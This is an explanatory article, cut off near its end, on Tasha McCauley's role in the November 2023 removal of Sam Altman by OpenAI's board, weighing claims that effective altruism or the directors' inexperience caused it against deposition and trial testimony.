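# Tasha McCauley, effective altruism and the 2023 OpenAI board: the criticisms and the replies

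## Who Tasha McCauley is and what the OpenAI board did in November 2023

Tasha McCauley is a technology entrepreneur who sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from November 2018 to November 2023. On 17 November 2023, she and three other directors removed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Within five days, Altman had the job back and McCauley had lost her seat. Critics blamed the firing on the directors' lack of experience and on the ties that McCauley and another director, Helen Toner, had to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Defenders replied that the board had evidence that it could not trust Altman. Much of the dispute concerns details that early press coverage reported imprecisely, such as which charity McCauley helped to oversee and whom the OpenAI board was supposed to serve.

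### Career and years at OpenAI

McCauley's business career was in robotics and mapping. She sits on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, which lists her as a former chief executive of GeoSim Systems and a co-founder of Fellow Robots. GeoSim makes three-dimensional computer models of cities. Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman* described her as still running GeoSim in November 2023, so either she left later or the profile was out of date. Other profiles from that month also listed a post at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, but her GovAI biography does not mention it.

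McCauley's testimony about her time at OpenAI became public in May 2026, when lawyers played parts of her video deposition to a jury in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought the lawsuit, claiming that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned a charitable mission to enrich insiders. According to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) report on the hearing, McCauley joined the board in November 2018 and resigned in November 2023, after Altman's return. She testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's nonprofit structure when she joined, and had thought it would help the organisation withstand pressure from investors.

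Documents from the time fit those dates. The day after the firing, Loeber went through archived web pages and the nonprofit's tax filings for *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. McCauley was on the list of directors for 2018, but Loeber found no announcement of her appointment or account of how it came about. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) listed her as one of five directors who did not work for the company. By the time of the firing she had served for five years. Of the independent directors, who neither worked for OpenAI nor had a financial stake in it, only Adam D'Angelo had served longer, by about seven months.

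### Effective altruism, and McCauley's posts

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good, and then act on the answer. They compare causes by how many lives a problem affects, how much good extra work would do, and how many people are already working on it. These comparisons have led members to fund malaria nets, campaign for farm animals and, in many cases, worry about AI. An AI system more capable than people might cause an irreversible catastrophe if it pursued aims its makers never intended or if someone malicious controlled it, and for years very few people worked on preventing one. In these comparisons, even a small chance of losing everyone alive and every later generation can outrank a certain but much smaller harm. Members disagree about how large the chance is and how much weight future people should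 get. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* describes EA as a movement that claims to put the dangers of AI ahead of short-term profits, which covers only one of its concerns.

In 2021 McCauley became a trustee of Effective Ventures (EV UK), a British charity. This was her most direct tie to the effective altruism (EA) movement. Press reports often put her on the board of "the Centre for Effective Altruism" instead, because both the charity and one of its projects have used that name. EV UK started out as the Centre for Effective Altruism and took in several projects, including 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Another project, a group that builds up the EA community, was also called the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it kept the name when the charity became Effective Ventures.

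The reports used an outdated name for the charity, but the connection they described was real. EV UK's projects were not separate legal bodies, and its trustees were ultimately responsible for all of them, including the centre. McCauley helped oversee the centre in that sense, but she did not run it.

She was still a trustee of EV UK on the day of the firing, and gave up the position in early 2024. She had wanted to leave about a year earlier, but stayed while the charity looked for new trustees and dealt with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors.

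Her other post was at GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. In November 2023 she and Toner both sat on its advisory board, which had six members, according to Loeber. Both now sit on its four-member board of directors. GovAI is a research organization rather than a membership body of the EA movement, but Loeber reports that most of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded a large share of EA work.

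### A charity's board above a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do most of the work that people do, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they expected to raise as a charity, so they set up a for-profit company underneath the nonprofit and limited what anyone could earn from it.

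Under the terms OpenAI announced in 2019, investors and employees could receive returns up to a cap, which for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. Everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and all investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their returns, even if that cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

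Directors of an ordinary company look after its shareholders' interests, but OpenAI's directors had no such duty to investors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify as an expert, told the jury in 2026 that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. They oversee the people who manage the organisation day to day. According to The Mendocino Voice's report of his testimony, Schizer said one of their most important tasks is to choose the chief executive and judge that person's performance.

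Microsoft had the most to lose from this arrangement of any investor. It put in $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. The investment did not give it a seat on the nonprofit's board, as The Fletcher School at Tufts University notes.

At the start of 2023 that board had nine members, three of whom left by July. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, resigned in March. She had served since 2020, according to her testimony, as reported in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July to run for president. The board had not filled any of the three seats by November, which left these six people.

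| Director | Job in November 2023 | Employee or independent | On the board since | Documented EA-linked posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Employee | 2015 | None |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | Employee | 2017 | None |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Employee | 2017 | None |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Independent | April 2018 | None |
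| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Independent | November 2018 | Trustee of EV UK; GovAI advisory board |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Independent | September 2021 | GovAI advisory board; earlier, staff at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy |

Toner came across effective altruism as a student in Melbourne. Before joining OpenAI's board, she worked for GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board that year. When he left in 2021, he invited Toner to take his place. Her employer, CSET, had started with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

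The three departures cut the board from nine directors to six, which lowered the majority from five votes to four. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner cast the four votes against Altman.

### From 17 to 22 November

Around noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the four directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. Within half an hour, Sutskever called Brockman and told him he would lose the chair of the board but could keep his job. About thirty minutes later, OpenAI (2023) announced that a review by the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered the board's work, and that the directors no longer had confidence in him. The statement gave no examples. Mira Murati,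 the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, quit the same day.

By Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return, and the board had reportedly agreed in principle to step down, but no deal followed. On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati by now wanted Altman back. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and all four signed a memo telling staff that they stood by their decision. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, dates Murati's term to 17 to 19 November and Shear's to 19 to 21 November.

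The four split on Monday 20 November. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to leave unless the board resigned, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and Sutskever signed the staff's letter. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X, as quoted by Fox Business. The other three, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, reached terms with Altman late on Tuesday 21 November, and by Wednesday 22 November he was chief executive again.

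Under the deal, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo kept his, and the new members were Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The Mendocino Voice reports that McCauley resigned, while Fortune (2026) describes both her and Toner as ousted. Both descriptions fit, since her resignation was one of the terms of the settlement.

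Neither Altman nor Brockman returned to the board at first, and Altman accepted an investigation of his conduct, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out for the new directors. When it ended in March 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that Altman would rejoin the board and that three new directors would join it. The nonprofit has since become the OpenAI Foundation, and in October 2025 ordinary shares replaced the capped returns in the company below it. The foundation directors listed in OpenAI's *Our structure* include only two members of the November 2023 board, Altman and D'Angelo.

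## Did effective altruism cause the firing?

Vinod Khosla, the first venture capitalist to invest in OpenAI, blamed effective altruism within days of the firing. He wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have set back the benefits of AI, including free doctors for everyone and near-free tutors for every child. He argued that founders like Altman should lead companies because good founders do far more good than bad ones do harm. In December he was still blaming "misinformed board members applying the wrong religion" (Fortune, 2023).

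The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023) reached the same conclusion by elimination. An OpenAI executive had said that the removal was not a response to malfeasance, so the article treated the board's complaint about Altman's candour as a pretext. It attributed the vote to a fear, "seemingly shared by each member of the coup", that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Semafor, a news site, said that three of the six directors had deep ties to effective altruism. It also blamed "EA's strange detachment from practical expertise", in a passage quoted in Lovely's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* Fortune (2023) was more careful. On 20 November it compared OpenAI with FTX, since both had links to effective altruism, but called OpenAI's case "more complicated".

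The charge that effective altruism caused the firing depends on three claims: that McCauley and Toner were effective altruists, that effective altruism gives its members a reason to remove a chief executive who moves fast, and that this reason decided the vote. Early coverage concentrated on the directors' ties to effective altruism, which are easy to document but not enough to show why four people voted as they did.

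### Were McCauley and Toner effective altruists?

In the week of the firing, an OpenAI spokesman told the technology site VentureBeat, "None of our board members are effective altruists." In response, The Daily Beast cited McCauley's trusteeship, the GovAI posts, Toner's talks at EA conferences and Toner's time at Open Philanthropy, where her job was to help grantmaking grow from $10 million a year to more than $200 million. Gizmodo also contrasted the denial with the directors' ties to effective altruism.

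Much of the disagreement was over what "effective altruist" means. The term can describe someone who holds a post in one of the movement's organisations, shares its beliefs, or acts on its behalf. Nobody seriously disputes that both women had held such posts. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* described them as having worked in the movement, and when they lost their board seats, some of the movement's members called them senior figures in it.

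The directors' beliefs are harder to establish, because effective altruism has no general membership roll and the spokesman may have meant only that no director used the label. But McCauley spent years as a trustee of the charity that houses the movement's central projects, so she probably agrees with much of what they do.

There is much less evidence that either woman was acting for the movement. The Daily Beast wrote that doomsayers had "hijacked" OpenAI, but named no EA organisation or donor that had asked for Altman's removal. A director who took such an instruction would have breached her duty of loyalty to OpenAI, so this is a serious accusation to base only on a CV.

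Adam D'Angelo was the third board member Semafor linked to effective altruism. He held no documented position in the movement, and at least one reader inside it objected that he had no deep ties to it either. Counting him raises the number of effective altruists among the four who voted against Altman from two to three.

Toner's board seat does go back to an EA funder, Open Philanthropy, which got the seat openly and with OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the 2017 grant. Under the partnership, Karnofsky, whose seat Toner later took, was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director.

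McCauley's appointment has no comparable documentation. But she joined OpenAI's board about three years before she became a trustee of EV UK, so that trusteeship, her most direct tie to effective altruism, cannot explain her appointment.

### Did the movement's ideas give them a reason to act?

Effective altruist beliefs could have caused the firing. Someone who gives great weight to a small chance of human extinction should be willing to sacrifice a lot of commercial value to reduce it, and might well prefer a chief executive who moved more slowly. The best evidence that a director thought this way is a remark Toner made after the firing, which Sutskever described in a deposition on 1 October 2025. OpenAI's executives had told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered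 it, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but at that moment his answer was "definitely" no.

OpenAI's investors had agreed to put the Charter before their returns. Toner's view sounds fanatical to an investor, but she could have taken it from the company's own agreements rather than from effective altruism.

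People outside the movement also feared advanced AI. To cover the whole group, The Daily Beast's explanation had to include Sutskever, who had reportedly commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI and set it on fire, and Emmett Shear, who wanted to cut the pace of AI development from a ten to a two. Neither man's opinions depended on holding a position in an EA organization. The article conceded that Altman worried about AI risk too. If "effective altruism" means any serious worry about where AI is heading, the term doesn't distinguish Altman from the people who fired him.

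The movement's ideas had also worked in OpenAI's favor. In 2017, the same concern about AI risk led Open Philanthropy to give OpenAI money and help oversee it. Effective altruism could have motivated the firing, but so could OpenAI's mission.

### What decided the vote

Parts of McCauley's 2025 deposition became public in January 2026. In *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Heath (2026) published an exchange in which a lawyer asked her about six incidents and she agreed that each had played a part in the firing.

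Two of the six incidents did not directly involve safety reviews. Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT before OpenAI released it in November 2022. He also misrepresented McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board.

Three more concerned the joint safety board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft to review models before release. Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, dates this statement to the winter of 2022. Altman also failed to tell them that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the joint board's review. And he said that OpenAI's legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, did not need review. McCauley said the directors "saw screenshots to that effect".

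The remaining incident was Altman's stalling over adding an AI safety expert to the board. McCauley's answer on this was more qualified than the others. She said the failure to add independent members, including one from AI safety, "exacerbated our concerns".

Of the six incidents, only the dispute over the safety expert was about what OpenAI should do. The complaint in the other five is that Altman told someone something false or failed to inform the board. A director who thought AI risk was nonsense would still have had grounds to object to all five. However, McCauley was answering yes or no to a list someone else had made. Her answers show that these incidents mattered to her, but not how much each one mattered or what else she was considering.

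Toner gave much the same explanation before either woman's deposition became public. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024), she said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, quoted her in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* as saying the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". He argued that her complaints were first about trust and only then about safety.

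McCauley's video testimony at the trial in May 2026 supported the same conclusion. She said the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, which covered resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the directors. She traced "repeated crisis events" to his behaviour. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, adding that the board was hearing of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty. According to Fortune, Toner told the same jury that there had been "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight.

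Altman rejects this. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, told Altman on the stand that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News, and he spoke of "misunderstandings". When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

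Those are general answers to specific accusations. The reply about the attempt to remove Toner is closer to a rebuttal. A person familiar with Altman's perspective told The New Yorker in 2023 that Altman admitted having been "ham-fisted" about it but denied trying to manipulate the board.

McCauley and Toner, the two directors with roles in effective altruism, had their own conduct to defend, and Musk's side put their testimony before the jury. But much of their account also came from people with no such roles, which makes it stronger.

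Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that it had not been feasible earlier, because most of the board was friendly to Altman, and that the departures of 2023 made it feasible. He then wrote a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors, and thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever believed Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo as a disappearing email, only to the independent directors, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to make them go away.

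The parts of the memo that lawyers discussed in the deposition deal mostly with how Altman managed people. One section describes him setting Mira Murati against Daniela Amodei, an executive who later co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company. Another faults him for neither accepting nor rejecting demands by Daniela's brother Dario to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. A section on GPT-4 Turbo does concern safety review, but its heading accuses Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive.

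Sutskever was also unlikely to have joined an EA plot. He had seldom dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023 and knew only vaguely that Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favorably with OpenAI's. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he told Altman that he supported removing her.

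The memo is better evidence of why Sutskever acted than of what Altman did. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever never asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and he admitted under questioning that he did not know whether the model had gone through review. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati, who was never a director, has since testified under oath that Altman wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Her testimony is firsthand evidence on one of the six incidents.

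D'Angelo had reasons of his own to distrust Altman. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo should probably step down because his conflict of interest had grown too large. Altman saw a conflict because D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold a product built on several firms' language models. Toner testified that this did not meet the directors' agreed test for a conflict, and that Altman and Brockman seemed to be "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively. D'Angelo also started the inquiry into the startup fund after other investors questioned him about it over dinner. His email to the board led to the discovery that Altman owned the fund.

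The firing can be explained without effective altruism. Removing Altman took four votes, so the two directors with posts at EA organizations could not have done it alone. The other two who voted for it had grievances about lying and about control of the board. WilmerHale's investigation for the next board also found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not driven the decision.

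A weaker version of Khosla's charge survives. It is reasonable to think that McCauley's and Toner's concern about AI made them less forgiving of false statements about safety than other directors would have been, and Sutskever and D'Angelo could not have removed Altman by themselves either. Four of the six incidents involve safety reviews or safety expertise, and a director with a background in retail banking might not have minded an unreviewed test in India. According to Heath, the experts whom OpenAI considered for the board were Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, all of whom work on the risks that worry effective altruists most. Toner recalled that Altman generally proposed people with commercial startup experience. But concern about AI was part of a director's job, because OpenAI's unusual structure existed to put the mission first. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit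 is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, an article on the trial, reports McCauley's worry that Altman was not forthcoming enough for that structure to work.

The most suggestive evidence for the charge is that the board considered a merger with Anthropic in the days after the firing. OpenAI's lawyers plainly see a connection. In Sutskever's deposition, one of them, Sarah Eddy, asked about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, then Open Philanthropy's link to Karnofsky, then Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic.

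According to Zvi Mowshowitz's article about the deposition, *OpenAI*, Toner says that Sutskever's account of the merger talks is untrue, and that the idea was considered only very briefly and had nothing to do with the rest of the events. Even in Sutskever's account, the talks came after the vote. The directors might have held them because they wanted a safety-minded rival to take over OpenAI, or because their company was falling apart and they needed somebody to run it.

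### Was the movement a scapegoat?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and shares many of the movement's worries about it, thinks blaming effective altruism for the firing was a deliberate diversion. He argues that the attempt to fire Altman was mostly about "ordinary business issues", and that the diversion drew attention away from Altman's conduct and cleared the way for a friendlier board. In *OpenAI #12*, he called the story of an EA coup a false narrative spread largely by Altman's allies, with help from people hostile to anyone worried about AI. He says that later leaks and anonymous sources confirmed the main points of his account.

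His account of the causes of the firing is well supported, but the claim of a deliberate diversion is harder to prove. Khosla was an investor with a great deal to lose, and he may have believed what he wrote. The board had also made it easy to believe that effective altruism was behind the firing. It accused Altman of a lack of candour but refused to give an example, so journalists looked for a motive without needing a campaign to prompt them. They found two directors with EA roles, barely two weeks after a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud.

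However, there is good reason to think that OpenAI's executives were considering the movement's reputation before the firing. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2023 that executives had been discussing Toner's future in a group chat that included Sutskever. About two days before the vote, they wrote that the company needed to shed its EA associations. One of them wanted to keep the press from portraying OpenAI as "a bunch of effective altruists". If the report is right, executives were privately trying to shed those associations in the same week as the spokesman's denial to VentureBeat.

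Altman's colleagues wanted Toner gone partly because of her ties to effective altruism, and his attempt to remove her helped persuade the board that it could not trust him. The movement therefore played a part that Khosla did not have in mind, and its bad reputation may have contributed as much to the crisis as its beliefs did.

Not everyone who works with Altman accepts that there was misconduct to cover up. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said after Sutskever's testimony came out that he expected history to judge Altman "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Mowshowitz, who quotes Achiam, thinks this is clearly wrong, but says he would not swap Altman for a generic replacement.

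Some effective altruists have criticised their own side more harshly, for reasons unlike Khosla's. One complained that the movement had tried to play politics with OpenAI and had done it badly. In this critic's account, the movement gave Altman money and credibility in return for a board seat without first establishing that it could trust him. Its members then mostly refrained from criticising him for years, and Toner apologised for the mild criticism in her paper. The board then dismissed him without a warning or a chance to answer.

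Semafor reported that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the movement's most prominent backers, was now questioning the merits of running companies on the basis of its philosophy. Another member thought Semafor had overstated Tallinn's remark, and that he meant only that governance arrangements like OpenAI's were not enough.

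## Were the directors too inexperienced for the job?

The complaint that the board dismissed Altman without a warning or a chance to respond is about competence and has little to do with effective altruism. Many people with no view on the movement share it. They tend to conflate three claims: that the directors lacked relevant experience, that they carried out the firing badly, and that they were wrong to fire Altman at all.

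The claims that the directors were too inexperienced, that the firing went badly and that it was the wrong decision could each be true without the others. Veteran directors sometimes mishandle a dismissal, and a novice with good lawyers can get through one. A board can also judge its chief executive correctly but fail to persuade anyone else, or follow every rule and fire the wrong person. The evidence that this firing went badly is overwhelming, but it doesn't settle the other two claims.

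### Experience in board matters

The most damaging testimony about inexperience came from Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted for the firing. In his October 2025 deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked him whether the process before the removal had been correct. He said it was "rushed", and that he thought the reason was the board's inexperience "in board matters".

Eddy also asked how often McCauley and Toner came to OpenAI. Sutskever had seen McCauley there about as often as the board met. He said she attended meetings in person "from time to time" but could not confirm that she always did. He thought Toner, who he believed lived in Washington at least part of the time, did not always come in person. These answers are about physical presence and do not show that either woman missed a meeting. Sutskever said the two seemed to have "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations,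 but found this hard to assess. When Eddy asked whether he saw them as experts in AI safety, the lawyers argued about relevance, and he never answered.

Sutskever was not a neutral witness, since he still had a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But much of his testimony hurt Altman, and the remark about inexperience also reflects badly on Sutskever, because he had sat on the board longer than McCauley. He testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about the firing. This was the board's worst misjudgement, and Sutskever shared it even though he was the only one of the four directors who worked at OpenAI and so was best placed to avoid it.

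Altman was gentler in *Reflections*, a post from January 2025. He called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included", and wrote that it had taught him the importance of a board with "diverse viewpoints and broad experience". He was right to include himself, because he had been a director since 2015 and shared responsibility for any lack of experience on the board.

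McCauley had more board experience than the profiles of November 2023 suggested. She had served on OpenAI's board for five years and on EV UK's for about two, where she had to deal with the collapse of FTX. She had also been a chief executive, though of a far smaller company than OpenAI. Arguably, none of this prepared her to remove the head of one of the most closely watched companies in the world, but few people have ever done that.

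At least one episode shows McCauley doing the ordinary work of an independent director. Toner testified, in a passage that Heath published, that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's campaign while still expecting Hurd to return to the board. McCauley, D'Angelo and Toner told Altman it seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Such a large donation would have made it harder for Hurd to supervise Altman as a director.

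### The WilmerHale review

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, criticized how the board carried out the firing. He told the jury on 11 May 2026 that it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He thought a director should have called him beforehand, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner. He had asked board members for specifics afterwards but did not get clear answers, so he was guessing when he said there might have been some "jealousies".

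Nadella had sided with Altman during the crisis, and Microsoft was a defendant in the lawsuit. The directors had no duty to consult an investor before firing a chief executive. Still, OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and a board that surprises such a partner should at least have an explanation ready.

The closest thing to an independent judgement on the process is the review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a special committee of the new board hired on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the review found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling key stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to respond to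 their concerns. It also found that they had believed removing him would ease the company's internal management problems, and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

Other findings favoured the directors. WilmerHale concluded that their public statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, accurately described their decision and their reasons for it. The firm found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, and ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners. This is compatible with McCauley's testimony that false statements about safety reviews influenced her, because a director can lose trust in someone who misdescribes a safety process even if she doesn't think the product is dangerous.

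WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Many readers took this to mean that he had been cleared. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) was more precise in its text than in its headline, reporting that the review had cleared him of wrongdoing that would have *mandated* his firing. Boards are rarely obliged to fire a chief executive. They usually do it because they have lost confidence in the person, as WilmerHale found this board had.

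People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same few paragraphs of the summary. Some argue that WilmerHale cannot have found that Altman lied to the board, because proven lies would surely have mandated his removal. Marcus argues that Altman's actions must have played some part in the breakdown of trust, because OpenAI would have announced it if the breakdown had existed only in the directors' imagination. Marcus's argument is stronger, since the first depends on a standard for "mandate" that OpenAI never disclosed. But both try to infer the contents of a report that the public has not seen. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman made any particular false statement, and OpenAI did not name the witnesses.

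The circumstances of the review also limit its weight as evidence. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, hired WilmerHale. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, although he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. In her deposition, McCauley questioned whether Taylor could make disinterested decisions about Altman, who had proposed him for the board before the firing. D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor at that time, and McCauley recalled, though she wasn't certain, that Taylor himself had raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Raising it would be to Taylor's credit, but it would also support her concern.

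The timing of the review may have mattered more than anyone's friendships. It began two weeks after Altman's return. If it had found that he had to go, the new board would have had to dismiss him again, when the first dismissal had nearly caused most of the staff to leave.

### Weak evidence, and no reasons

WilmerHale's criticism that the directors made no full inquiry is well founded. According to Sutskever's deposition, his memo relied on Mira Murati, and he rarely checked what she told him. He wrote, for example, that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also passed on something Murati had told him about Brockman's departure from an earlier job, without asking Brockman.

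In the memo, Sutskever suggested people to interview, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had followed up these suggestions and had not discussed them with the other directors. He had not spoken to Diane Yoon either, although she had attended meetings between Murati and Altman that he described. Asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said it "didn't occur to me". He now regards secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation", which the board failed to carry out.

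But the directors also had evidence that did not come from the memo. They knew firsthand that nobody had warned them about ChatGPT, and McCauley knew whether she had said that Toner should leave the board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Toner found out that the joint safety board had approved only one of the three GPT-4 enhancements Altman said it had. On a podcast covered in ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, Toner also said that two executives had described their experiences with Altman to the board and supplied evidence. Discussions about dismissing him had begun by October 2023, so although the process was rushed, the directors were not acting only on a document they had just received.

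Murati has since repeated her main complaint under oath, testifying that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (quoted in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, Khaleej Times, 2026). *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of criticisms of Altman's management that she wrote in September 2022, the year before the board fired him, and apparently shared with him. The directors' main source was therefore fairly reliable, at least about her own dealings with Altman, but they were lucky, because they had done little to check what she told them.

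Murati was much less help to the directors as an ally. The four made her interim chief executive, so they needed her to defend the decision, but within days she was the first to sign the staff's letter against them. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the firing before she would serve, and did not realise that her own support would do that. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's testimony suggests a simpler explanation, which is that she may never have thought her concerns, which she called "completely management related", justified dismissing Altman. The directors needed to find out whether she did before they gave her the job.

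The directors then told almost nobody why they had acted. Their announcement contained no examples, and neither did the passages Field quotes from their statement that Sunday, which blamed Altman's "lack of transparency" for undermining their supervision of the company. Meanwhile, according to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors were hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Employees who wanted to know what had happened had only a vague explanation from the board to weigh against that claim.

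Secrecy made sense before the vote because Sutskever feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear if he heard of them, and an investigator questioning dozens of colleagues would have alerted him. After the vote, the best reason for silence was the risk to the people who had complained. A section of Sutskever's memo was headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", and a detailed public statement could easily have identified her. Altman was back in charge within five days, so it was reasonable to fear that he might be able to retaliate.

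However, this does not explain why the directors gave no examples. They could have said that they learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, or that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, without exposing any employee. Toner disclosed both facts in public six months later. Lawyers may have advised the board that detailed accusations would invite a lawsuit, but two well-documented examples would have carried much less risk than a full account. The examples might also have given Nadella and the staff a reason to wait. WilmerHale found that the board never gave Altman a chance to respond. The board could have given him one by putting him on leave while an outside firm investigated.

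### A short-handed and misinformed board

Some of the board's weakness came from the three seats that had fallen vacant earlier in 2023, which the directors had tried to fill. Four safety researchers were under consideration, but Altman preferred people with start-up experience. Toner agreed in her deposition that he was "dragging his feet" and had contributed significantly to the deadlock.

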